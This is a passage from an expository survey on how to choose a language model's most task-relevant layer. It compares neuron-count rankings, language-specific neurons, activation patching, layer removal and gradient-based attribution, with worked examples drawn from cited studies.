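Write $s(u)$ for the score of unit $u$, $\text{layer}(u)$ for the layer it belongs to, and $T_k$ for the set of the $k$ units with the highest $s(u)$. The per-layer count and the chosen layer are then

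$$c_\ell(k) = \left|\{u \in T_k : \text{layer}(u) = \ell\}\right|, \qquad \ell^* = \arg\max_\ell\, c_\ell(k).$$

Suppose a model has three layers of four units. The scores are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 in layer 1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in layer 2, and 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in layer 3. With $k = 5$, layer 2 has three of the top units and the other layers have one each, so the method chooses layer 2. With $k = 2$, layers 1 and 3 tie and layer 2 has none. The result can therefore depend on $k$, which researchers have chosen in quite different ways.

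A layer's count means little unless it is compared with the count expected by chance. If relevance had nothing to do with depth, each of BERT's 13 layers would contain about 31 of the top 400 neurons. In a model whose layers differ in width, wider layers would contain more top neurons by chance, so one would have to divide each count by the layer's width.

Pooling also assumes that scores are comparable across layers. As with the mixing weights of Tenney and colleagues, larger values need less weight, so ranking neurons by weight places large-valued ones too low. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) notes that the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers, and recommends rescaling every neuron to the same mean and variance before training the classifier.

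### Ways to score a unit

The most common score in the early work is the probe weight. The researcher trains one linear classifier on all the units at once and ranks the units by the absolute value of their weights.

A simpler score is the difference in class means, which is how much higher or lower a unit's average activation is when the property is present:

$$s(u) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[a_u \mid y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[a_u \mid y = 0]\,\right|,$$

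where $a_u$ is the activation of the unit and $y$ is 1 if the text has the property. These two scores can disagree. Suppose one unit's activation is the label plus some random noise, and a second unit's activation is the noise alone. The second unit has the same mean in both classes, so its difference in means is zero. A probe will nevertheless give it as much weight as the first, because subtracting the second unit from the first leaves exactly the label.

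Activation frequency measures how often a unit's activation is above zero, for example on 60% of French tokens and 2% of English ones. It ignores the size of the activation. Like the difference in means, it scores each unit separately. Sajjad and colleagues point out that such scores miss groups of units that carry a property jointly.

Attribution scores a unit by its effect on the model's output. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that the model gives to the right answer when the unit has the value $v$. The version called integrated gradients adds up the slope of $F$ as the unit's value rises from zero to its actual level:

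$$s(u) = a_u \int_0^1 F'(\alpha a_u)\, d\alpha.$$

For a unit scaled on its own, this equals $F(a_u) - F(0)$, the probability the model would lose if the unit were zero. According to Sajjad and colleagues, researchers have used attribution to find feed-forward neurons that express particular facts. Attribution shows that a unit matters for a prediction but not which property it represents, whereas the other three scores have the opposite limitation.

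### From ranked neurons to layers

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, developed the probe-weight ranking on translation and language models built from recurrent networks. They trained a logistic regression to predict a label $l_i$, such as a part of speech, from the activations at word $x_i$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|_2^2.$$

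The first term is the usual classifier loss. The second, with strength $\lambda_1$, pushes most weights towards zero and leaves a few specialised neurons. On its own, it might keep one of a group of neurons that behave alike and drop the rest, so the third term, with strength $\lambda_2$, spreads weight across the group. Using both penalties is called elastic-net regularisation. Their balance affects how many top-ranked neurons are counted in each layer, since neighbouring layers have similar states.

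A task with 45 parts of speech gives each neuron 45 weights, which Dalvi and colleagues had to merge into one ranking. For each label, they sorted the neurons by absolute weight and selected from the top until the selected neurons held a given share of the label's total. If the weights for "noun" were 5, 3, 1 and 1, the first neuron would hold 50% of the total and the first two 80%. They began with a very small share and listed the neurons selected for any label. Then they raised the share step by step, adding newly selected neurons to the end of the list.

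This procedure places neurons for every label near the top of the ranking, but labels that depend on many neurons contribute more of them as the share rises. At a share of 25%, nouns, verbs and adjectives each contributed several dozen neurons, and the names of months only a couple.

To check the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues set all but the top tenth of the neurons to zero. In a translation model, this lowered accuracy on English parts of speech from 93.5% to 69.8%, while keeping only the bottom tenth lowered it to 15.8%. The trained classifier therefore relied mostly on the top-ranked neurons. The gap was much smaller when they trained new classifiers, which reached 89.1% on the top tenth and 80.6% on the bottom tenth, so the lowest-ranked neurons still contained most of the information needed for tagging.

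That paper examined how many neurons encode a property. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied the method to transformers in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* and counted the top neurons in each layer, where a neuron is one coordinate of the layer's output. They studied the recurrent model ELMo, a transformer version of ELMo, and BERT and XLNet, which are the same size but have different training objectives. For each model, they joined each word's activations from all layers into one vector and trained a single elastic-net classifier on these vectors.

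They replaced the manual choice of the two penalties with a search. Each pair of values received the score

$$S(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = 0.5\,(A_t - A_b) - 0.5\,(A_z - A_l),$$

where $A_t$ and $A_b$ are the accuracies with only the top or only the bottom 20% of neurons switched on, $A_z$ is the accuracy without any penalty, and $A_l$ is the accuracy with the current pair. The first bracket favours penalties that separate important neurons from unimportant ones, and the second counts the accuracy lost in doing so.

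To choose $k$, they retrained the classifier on the top 1% of neurons, then the top 2%, and so on, until it came within half a percentage point of the classifier that had all of them. This produced the following numbers:

| Task | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the model | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Parts of speech | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| Semantic tags (such as location or event) | 400 | 400 | 716 | 307 |
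| Phrase boundaries | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 983 |
| Grammatical role of each word (CCG tags) | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 | 1,014 |

A classifier using 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons (4%) tagged 95.86% of words correctly, compared with 96.04% using all of them. Selectivity also rose, from 14.5 to 31.7 points, because a classifier with fewer inputs is less able to memorise the tags of individual words. When the allowed loss in accuracy was two points instead of half a point, 250 neurons were enough.

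In XLNet and the transformer ELMo, the top neurons for parts of speech came mostly from the lower layers, and none came from XLNet's word vectors. In BERT and ELMo, they came from every layer. For semantic tags, the first layer above the word vectors had the largest share in every model except BERT, where layers 4 to 7 had the most. For CCG tags, which describe how each word combines with its neighbours in the sentence, more of the top neurons came from the higher layers. BERT followed the same trend, although its top neurons were spread across many layers on every task.

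The evidence is weaker for CCG tags than for parts of speech. With only the top fifth of BERT's neurons switched on, the CCG classifier reached 75.1%, compared with 71.1% for a random fifth. For parts of speech, the figures were 90.2% and 28.5%. The layer counts for CCG in BERT are therefore based on a ranking that did only slightly better than random selection.

Counting neurons for a whole task can also hide large differences between its labels. In all four models, the neurons for foreign words were in the final layers, while those for adjectives were at or near the word vectors. The layer with the most part-of-speech neurons overall would therefore be a poor choice for detecting foreign words.

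Durrani and colleagues argue that counting top-ranked neurons compares layers more fairly and more sharply than a layer sweep does. A sweep trains a separate classifier for each layer, so small differences in their scores can come from the training itself. In Voita and Titov's experiments, for example, changing the random seed reversed the order of ELMo's two layers. Counting uses a single classifier trained on all the layers at once, which divides its weight among them. Durrani and colleagues give the example of the transformer ELMo, where earlier work with one probe per layer had found layer 1 best for parts of speech but layers 2 and 3 almost as good. They write that those results were too close to place the task at layer 1 with confidence, whereas the count clearly favours that layer.

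This is an advantage if the question is which layer a classifier would use when it can choose. It matters less to someone building a detector on a single layer, who would do about equally well with any of the three. A sharp peak in the count also doesn't show that layers 2 and 3 lack the information, because a classifier that already has it from layer 1 gains little by reading it again.

The counts also agree with at least one other measure. In ELMo, most of the top neurons for parts of speech come from the first recurrent layer, which also had the shorter description length in Voita and Titov's work.

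In *RuSentEval*, Mikhailov, Taktasheva and colleagues (2021) ran both a layer sweep and a neuron count on five 12-layer multilingual encoders, using English and Russian sentences. They concluded that the two methods support each other. For example, on sentence length, most of the encoders had their best probes and most of their top neurons in the first four layers.

The details are more mixed. For one encoder, LaBSE, the paper also names the layers that dominate the count for three other properties in each language, and the sweep picks a layer in the same range in only three of the six cases:

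| Task for LaBSE | Layers with most top neurons | Layer with the best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word order, Russian | 2–4 | 5 |
| Wrong word order, English | 4–7 | 5 |
| Number of the subject, Russian | 1–4 | 3 |
| Number of the subject, English | 10–12 | 12 |
| Tense of the verb, Russian | 10–12 | 5 |
| Tense of the verb, English | 1–4 | 6 |

For Russian tense, the probe at layer 5 already reached 99.8% accuracy, and accuracy stayed nearly flat from there to the output. The neuron count may therefore reflect a difference between these layers that accuracy didn't show, or it may exaggerate a trivial one. Mikhailov and colleagues kept the top 20% of neurons, so one of the twelve layers could supply at most 42% of those kept, even if all its neurons were included.

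Neither paper chose a layer by counting its top-ranked neurons or features and then tested that choice. Durrani and colleagues come closest by suggesting that people could save computation by running the model only up to the layer with the most relevant neurons. But the model has to run up to the last layer that contains a needed neuron, which may come well after the layer that contains the most. In BERT, every layer contributed to the top neurons for parts of speech, so stopping early would lose some of them.

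### Neurons for particular languages

Later work applied the count to much larger models and mostly dropped the classifier. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for feed-forward neurons that activate mainly on text in one or two languages. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language through each model and recorded, for neuron $j$ in layer $i$, the share $p_{i,j}^k$ of tokens in language $k$ on which its activation was above zero. They then divided each neuron's shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and computed the entropy of the result:

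$$\text{LAPE}_{i,j} = -\sum_{k} p'^{\,k}_{i,j} \log p'^{\,k}_{i,j}.$$

A neuron with low entropy is active mainly in a few languages. For example, a neuron might be active on 60% of French tokens and on 2% of tokens in each of six other languages. After the division, French has a share of 0.83 and each of the others about 0.03, which gives an entropy of 0.75. A neuron that is equally active in all seven languages has an entropy of $\log 7$, or 1.95.

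Selecting neurons by low entropy alone would also include a neuron that fires on one French token in a million and never on anything else. Tang and colleagues therefore required every selected neuron to be active on a large share of tokens in at least one language, 51.5% for LLaMA-2 70B. They kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, about 23,000 out of 2.29 million in that model.

In LLaMA-2 70B, the second of the 80 layers has about 7,000 language-specific neurons, layers 5 to 47 have only around 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues argue that this is because the first layers convert text in many languages into a shared representation, and the last layers convert it back into the words of one language. In support, they found that the states for translations of the same text were most alike in the middle layers, where the counts are low.

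The selected neurons affect what the model writes. When Tang and colleagues switched off the French neurons of LLaMA-2 70B, the average quality of its French answers, as graded by GPT-4 on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 4.19 to 2.50. When they switched off random neurons instead, the average was 4.22. Since they switched off the French neurons in all layers together, the experiment supports the selection as a whole but doesn't show whether the second layer matters most. The language of the text may also be easy to decode from middle layers with few selected neurons, because the residual stream can carry that information forward from earlier layers.

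The U shape doesn't hold for every model, even in the same paper. BLOOM 7B has no language-specific neurons in its first four layers, and the number per layer rises almost steadily towards the top. About one-third of BLOOM's training text was English, compared with about 90% of LLaMA-2's.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) revises the score and reports counts for newer models. Its objection to the entropy score is that it discards everything about an activation except its sign. A neuron could be negative on all text but much more strongly negative on English, and its frequency of activation would be the same in every language. The new score instead compares the full distributions of activations. For languages $k$ and $k'$, with densities $p^k$ and $p^{k'}$, the overlap is

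$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\!\left(p^k(v),\, p^{k'}(v)\right) dv,$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that never share a value. The method splits the languages into two groups so as to make the largest overlap between the groups as small as possible. It selects the neuron if that overlap is low enough, below about 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B. If the smaller group has one language, the neuron is specific to that language. Otherwise it is specific to several, most often Chinese and Japanese.

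In Llama-3.1-8B, the new score assigned 188 neurons to English, while the entropy score assigned only 61. About 70% of the 188 had a negative average activation on English text. Replacing the activations of the 188 neurons with the average for other languages badly damaged the model's predictions of English, but doing the same to the 61 had almost no effect.

Counting layers from 1, these are the layers with the most selected neurons in the two papers:

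| Model | Number of layers | Score | Layer with the highest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 32 | Entropy | 1, for six of seven languages |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 80 | Entropy | 2, for six of seven languages |
| BLOOM 7B | 30 | Entropy | 30, for five of six languages |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Entropy | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Overlap, one language | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Overlap, several languages | 32 |
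| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | Entropy and both kinds of overlap | 36 |

The 2026 paper also describes its counts as U-shaped, but in Llama-3.1-8B the rise in the early layers is very small. By the entropy score, the first five layers hold 4% of the selected neurons and the last five hold 49%. In LLaMA-2 7B, which also has 32 layers, the same score put the peak at the early end. The two studies used very different amounts of text, 100 million tokens per language against 100,000, so the difference between the models may not be the only cause. Still, the layer with the highest count in one model does not reliably predict which layer will have it in another, even within one family of models.

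In Llama-3.1-8B, both single-language scores select the most neurons in layer 29, although only 989 neurons appear in both lists, out of 4,587 in one and 2,972 in the other. This is some evidence that a per-layer count can be more stable than the ranking it is based on. The count of neurons shared by several languages peaks in the last layer instead, so the best layer depends on whether the task is to recognise Japanese or either Japanese or Chinese.

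Neither paper used its counts to choose a layer. Both intervened on the selected neurons wherever they were in the model, and reported the counts as a description.

### Features and the choice of k

Features are counted the same way as neurons. Given a sparse autoencoder for every layer, one can pool their dictionaries and score the entries of $z$ instead of the coordinates of $h_\ell$. This pool is usually larger than the pool of neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, but autoencoders with 32,768 features per layer would give more than a million features to rank.

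*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) shows how researchers rank features and choose $k$, but it doesn't count the top-ranked features in each layer. The study examined whether Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B represent four relations between words: synonyms, antonyms, more general terms and more specific terms. For every layer and relation, Diera and Scherp ranked the autoencoder's features by absolute probe weight. They then measured how much the probe's score for the relation changed, on average, when they removed the top $k$ features.

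They capped $k$ at 327, which is 1% of the dictionary, and picked the smallest value from a fixed list that achieved at least 90% of the effect of all 327 features. This gave 256 features for Llama and 296 for Pythia and GPT-2. The rule hardly narrowed the selection for the two smaller models because the next lower value on the list, 256, fell short of the target. The features ranked 257 to 327 therefore accounted for more than a tenth of the effect in these models. This would be expected if the signal were spread over many features with no natural cutoff, in which case the cap determined $k$ more than the data did.

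When Diera and Scherp added a relation's selected features to the states of unrelated word pairs in Llama, the share of pairs that the probe assigned to that relation rose by 66 to 79 percentage points. In GPT-2, it rose by at most 9 points. Random features produced less than a tenth of the effect of the selected ones. Diera and Scherp stress that these results concern the probe's classifications, not the text the model would write.

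Diera and Scherp ranked features separately within each layer and selected the same number, $k$, from each, so their results cannot show which layer has the most top-ranked features. Comparing counts across layers would require ranking the features of all layers together, as Durrani and colleagues did with neurons. For their main results, Diera and Scherp used the single layer where changing the features affected the probe most.

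## The view that the best layer is the one the model's answer depends on

On the causal view, information is task-relevant only if changing it changes the model's answer, so the best layer is the one where a change has the most effect. A layer sweep finds where a classifier, or probe, can read a property, and a count of top-ranked units finds where the units associated with it are, but neither shows that the model uses the property at that layer. A probe may also respond to something merely correlated with the property, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, even excludes probing on its own from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's computations.

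### How activation patching works

The standard causal test is activation patching. The researcher starts with two prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers, for example "The capital of France is" (the clean prompt) and "The capital of Italy is" (the corrupted prompt). The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the state at every layer and token position.
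2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the state at one layer and position with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean answer.

The usual measure is the logit difference $D$, which is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome", before it converts the scores into probabilities. The normalised effect of patching layer $\ell$ at position $i$ is

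$$E_{\ell,i} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose $D$ is 4 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If patching the country's token after layer 10 raises $D$ from −3 to 2.6, the effect is $5.6/7 = 0.8$. If the same patch after layer 25 raises it only to −2.3, the effect is 0.1. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Values below 0 and above 1 are also possible.

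Researchers copy a clean state into the corrupted run to test whether that state is enough to restore the answer. They also patch in the opposite direction, copying a corrupted state into the clean run to test whether the answer depends on the original state. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes patching in this second direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports the percentage by which the logit difference falls under patches meant to make a model give the wrong name, where 0% means no change.

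The choice of position matters even more here than in a layer sweep. If one replaced the states at all positions after layer $\ell$, the rest of the run would be identical to the clean run, and the effect would be exactly 1 at every layer. With a single position, the values at both ends of the model are still fixed in advance. The prompts differ only in the country, so before the first layer the whole difference is at that token. After the last layer, the model predicts the next word from the state at "is" alone. For a 32-layer model, the effects might look like this:

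| Position patched | Before layer 1 | After layer 10 | After layer 20 | After layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| "is" | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The useful information here is between the start and end of the model, where the country's influence moves from one token to the other. Picking the layer with the largest effect wouldn't help, because that layer is at the start for one position and at the end for the other. To find which layers contribute to the answer, researchers patch what a layer adds to the residual stream (the output of its attention part or its feed-forward network) instead of the accumulated state.

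The choice of measure can exaggerate how much one layer stands out. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends continuous measures that are linear in the model's scores, such as the logit difference, for exploratory work. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only candidates, raising $D$ from −1 to 1 would raise the probability of "Paris" from 27% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 6 would add less than two percentage points. In an example with GPT-2 medium, a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 appeared as a jump in probability. Accuracy is even coarser, because it misses a layer's effect when the model gets close to the right answer but doesn't reach it.

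Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, an early and influential form of the method, in their 2022 paper *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They added random noise to the token vectors of a subject, such as the name of a building, instead of using a second prompt. Once the model no longer gave the right fact about the subject, they restored one saved state at a time. Restoring middle-layer states at the subject's last token recovered much of the right answer's lost probability, and they concluded that feed-forward networks in those layers recall facts.

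How clearly the last subject token stands out depends on the corruption method and the metric. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL, five adjacent layers at a time. With the subject replaced by another, the ratio measuring the weight of the last subject token was 4.33 by probability but 1.22 by logit difference. With added noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. These ratios compare token positions, not layers, but a researcher who patches only the last subject token has already relied on that comparison.

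### Removing a whole layer

Another test needs no second prompt. Because a layer only adds an update to the residual stream, a researcher can remove it by skipping the update, so that $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}$, and then see how much worse the model does. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, score layer $\ell$ as

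$$R_\ell = 1 - \frac{\max(A_{-\ell} - r,\, 0)}{\max(A - r,\, 0)},$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the full model, $A_{-\ell}$ its accuracy without the layer, and $r$ the accuracy of random guessing. Take a model that gets 70% on a test with four choices per question, so that $r$ is 25%. If it gets 40% without layer 8, the score of layer 8 is $1 - 15/45 = 0.67$. If it gets 74% without layer 20, the score of layer 20 is −0.09, meaning that the model does better without it.

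Some layers have negative scores, meaning that removing them raises accuracy. Removing block 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on one set of mathematics problems but lowered it by about 6% on a set of programming tasks. Removing block 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on the mathematics problems and about 1% on the programming tasks. A layer's importance therefore depends heavily on the task, though some layers matter for nearly every task. Removing layer 16 of OLMo lowered accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets.

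Removing layer 16 takes away only what that layer adds, whereas a probe on layer 16 reads what all the layers up to that point have added. If layer 16 computes something essential, the result may be just as readable at layer 20, because it stays in the residual stream. A detector could therefore work well at either layer, even if only layer 16 is essential to the model.

### Gradients as a cheaper substitute

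Patching takes many runs. With 32 layers and a prompt of 100 tokens there are 3,200 states to patch, each in its own run, and the number is far larger for individual neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Let $M(a)$ be the output measure as a function of one activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change that the patch would make. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect and its estimate as

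$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose $M(a) = a^2$, $a = 1$ and $\delta = 2$. The true effect is $9 - 1 = 8$, but the slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is $2 \times 2 = 4$. If $a = 0$, the slope is zero, so the estimate is zero for any patch. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this failure in real models. The gradient underestimates a component's effect where the output is locally flat, even if the model depends on that component.

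One remedy is integrated gradients, which add up the slope along the way. In the example, two steps of length 1 give $2 + 4 = 6$, and more steps bring the total closer to 8. Another remedy is to correct for curvature. The error of the estimate is

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. In the example, the curvature term is 4 and the remainder is zero, so the corrected estimate is exactly right. Zhang and Wang also use this term to flag unreliable estimates before anyone runs a patch. They divide its size by the size of $\hat{\Delta}$, and a ratio near 1, as in the example, warns that the error may be as large as the estimate itself.

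They found that most of the error in the estimates came from nonlinearities in the rest of the network, not in the patched component. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the component's curvature made the estimates worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, applying the full correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

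Attribution patching works well for some models and fails for others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and actual effects at each layer in models that control robots. For one model, $\pi_{0.5}$, the correlation between them was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the experimenters changed the direction given in an instruction, patching had a negative effect, but the gradient-based estimate was the largest positive one for any kind of change. Anyone who chooses a layer by gradients should therefore patch at least the few highest-scoring layers.

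### Readable information that the model does not use

The main argument for causal tests is that probes and interventions can pick out different layers. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared the two methods in a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and treats each as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information about the whole image and is the input to the final classifier. They trained their 12-layer model to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, and it reached 100% accuracy.

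In the most informative experiment, one image contained objects A and B and another contained only A. Huang and Chang copied the state at A's position from the two-object run into the one-object run. Because A was in both images, the patch added no visible object, but in the middle layers it changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. The reverse patch changed the answer from 2 to 1. The state at A evidently carried information about the total count, and the model used it.

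They then trained linear probes to predict the count from single tokens:

| Token and depth | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | Weakly | Yes |
| Object, final layers | Yes, above 90% | No |
| CLS, middle layers | Yes, above 90% | No |
| CLS, final layers | Yes, above 90% | Yes |

For object tokens, a layer sweep would choose the final layers, where changing the state doesn't affect the answer. This is partly because the classifier reads only CLS, so no object token can affect the answer after the last layer. The same is true of every token before the last one in a language model.

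Patching the middle-layer CLS token made no difference, even though the token already contained the count and later layers still had to read it. Huang and Chang suggest, as a preliminary explanation, that attention was still writing the count from the object tokens into CLS, which would overwrite the patched value.

The weak probe scores for middle-layer object tokens are harder to interpret. The probe had to distinguish ten counts, while the patches only had to change a 1 to a 2. With more objects, patches often changed the answer only partially. For example, copying a rectangle's state from an image of three objects into an image of one changed the answer to 2, never to 3. So the state may well have carried a rough signal that there were more objects, which would explain both results. A linear probe would also miss a count stored in nonlinear form, like the XOR label in the four-phrase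 example. The evidence comes from one small model and 20 pairs of images.

Language models show a similar gap between the information in their states and their answers. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", in which John is the one leaving, although Mary is the nearer name. A small instruction-tuned Qwen3 model answered only 25.0% of questions about such sentences correctly, while a linear probe on its states reached 90.3%. The probe's score is somewhat inflated because they took the best of many layers and token combinations. But the gap also appeared in a 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 58.3% on a paraphrasing version of the task, compared with 100% for the probe.

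Lu and colleagues also report preliminary patching evidence on where the gap arises. In instruction-tuned models, a probe can decode the answer about ten layers before the model's own output head can. The best layer for this task therefore depends on which of the two is used to decode the answer.

A model may fail to use the information in its layers, even the last one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials in which the model had just answered incorrectly. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies transformers that process strings of nested brackets, a task for which the correct method is known exactly. Probes could read three quantities from these transformers, including the nesting depth and which bracket must close next. Removing the directions that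 encode depth barely affected performance, but blocking the attention link to the bracket that must close next destroyed it.

Probe accuracy and causal effect disagree more often in some models than in others. According to *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), two Llama 3 models scored fairly high on both, while Qwen3 14B often had reasonable accuracy but little causal effect. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, likewise found that steering along a probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of 48 cases.

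### One causal layer among 32 readable ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, report an extreme difference between layers in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. They gave it written questions that either described a series of movements and asked whether they led back to the start, or asked for the value of a logical expression. A linear probe told the two kinds apart with an accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers.

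For the causal test, they removed a single direction from the state:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h^\top v)\, v,$$

where $v$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from the model's average image token to its average text token. Removing it at layer 5 (counting from 0) lowered accuracy on the navigation questions by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on the logical ones by 5.6. At layer 20, the same removal changed navigation accuracy by only 0.8 points. The probe gives no reason to prefer any layer, while the intervention clearly favours layer 5.

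The comparison is indirect because the probe identified the kind of question, whereas the removal affected the model's ability to answer it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the probe's perfect scores to vocabulary, since one set of questions contains words like "left" and "forward" and the other contains "True" and "False". Also, Chameleon-7B got fewer than half of the navigation questions right before the removal, although each has only two possible answers. Some of its errors were therefore probably failures to give a usable answer, and the removal may have made those failures more common instead of damaging the model's spatial reasoning.

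In other models, better-matched probes still gave a different best layer than the interventions did. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on navigation questions alone to predict whether the end point was ahead of or behind the start. In eight of ten model configurations, the earliest layer they probed gave the best result. In one of these, Liquid, the intervention had its largest effect at layer 27.

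The direction the model's answer depends on may also be a poor one to read from. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the equivalent direction at layer 8 had a very strong effect. But a probe given only the state's component along this direction distinguished the two kinds of question 54.0% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions.

### Why old information stays readable

The residual stream offers a simple explanation for layers that are readable but have no effect. Let $w$ be the direction that a probe reads. Its score at layer 20 is

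$$w^\top h_{20} = w^\top h_5 + \sum_{j=6}^{20} w^\top F_j(h_{j-1}).$$

If layers 6 to 20 write nothing along $w$, the sum is zero and the probe gives the same value at layer 20 as at layer 5. Suppose that layer 8 is the only later layer that uses the property, by copying it to the last token. Changing the property after layer 5, 6 or 7 then changes the answer, but changing it after layer 8 does not, even though the probe is equally accurate at all of these layers. A layer sweep of probe accuracy would therefore be flat and would not identify layer 8.

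Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, don't simply use the most accurate layer because, they write, high accuracy may reflect information that the stream has retained from many layers earlier. They look for the layer where a concept forms. For each layer, they compute the average probe score of texts that have the concept. They then choose the layer where this score rises most steeply, as long as the probe's accuracy there is close to the plateau. If the average scores at layers 10 to 14 were 2, 3, 11, 13 and 14, they would choose layer 12, even if the probe at layer 14 were slightly more accurate.

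They did not test retention against other explanations. Another weakness is that their rule's score is a dot product, so it rises when vectors get longer, even if the concept makes up no more of the state than before. In Gemma-2-2B, the rule chose layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness.

Palit and colleagues then traced, for each prompt, which transcoder features contributed to the probe's toxicity score at layer 22 and which contributed to the model's next word. Transcoder features resemble the features of a sparse autoencoder but reconstruct the output of a feed-forward network instead of a state. Removing the features that contributed only to the toxicity score lowered it from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing those that contributed only to the next word changed it every time and left the score at 101.8.

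The separation arises partly because both sets exclude the features they share. Removing these shared features lowered the toxicity score by 66.0 and changed the next word for 38% of the prompts. For truthfulness, removing the features specific to the probe changed the next word in 25% of cases. Still, the next word need not depend on the layer where a concept forms. Such a layer may suit a monitor for toxic content, because a model can detect that a quotation is toxic and then continue the text politely.

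### Scores of importance that disagree with each other

Replacing probes with measures of importance doesn't settle which layer to choose, because these measures can also contradict each other. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared two of them in reward models, which score a text's quality with a single number and are used to train chatbots. The final state is a sum of updates, and the reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates. Leaving aside the final normalisation, one can therefore split the reward exactly into a contribution from each attention part and each feed-forward network:

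$$r = w_r^\top h_0 + \sum_{\ell} \left( w_r^\top \text{attn}_\ell + w_r^\top \text{ffn}_\ell \right) + b_r.$$

Nadaf calls these contributions "attribution", but unlike attribution patching, they involve no gradients. For patching, Nadaf ran the model on a better and a worse answer to the same question, replaced one component's output in the better answer's run with its output from the worse answer's run, and recorded the change in reward.

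In Skywork, a reward model with 32 layers, the last three feed-forward networks contributed most to the reward for a pair of answers that differed in helpfulness (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units). Patching these networks had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first two feed-forward networks (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention component (6.09). Across all 64 components, the rank correlation between a component's contribution to the reward and its patching effect was −0.445. Averaged over three kinds of preference, the correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for a second model, ArmoRM.

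Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, so the averages are rough. The largest patching effects are also not always in early layers. On a pair that differed in correctness, they were in three attention components in the middle of Skywork. By contrast, the late networks dominated attribution across hundreds of pairs, and the last one was among the top ten components for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each category.

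Nadaf's untested explanation is that parallel paths can compensate for a missing late network, while nothing downstream can repair damage to an early one. Another explanation is that the patches did more than transfer a preference. On helpfulness, better and worse answers differed in reward by 6.4 on average, but patching the first feed-forward network changed the reward by 30.31. Unless the patched pair was very unusual, the normalised effect would be far above 1. The two answers use different words, so the patch gave the model feed-forward outputs from one text and token vectors from another.

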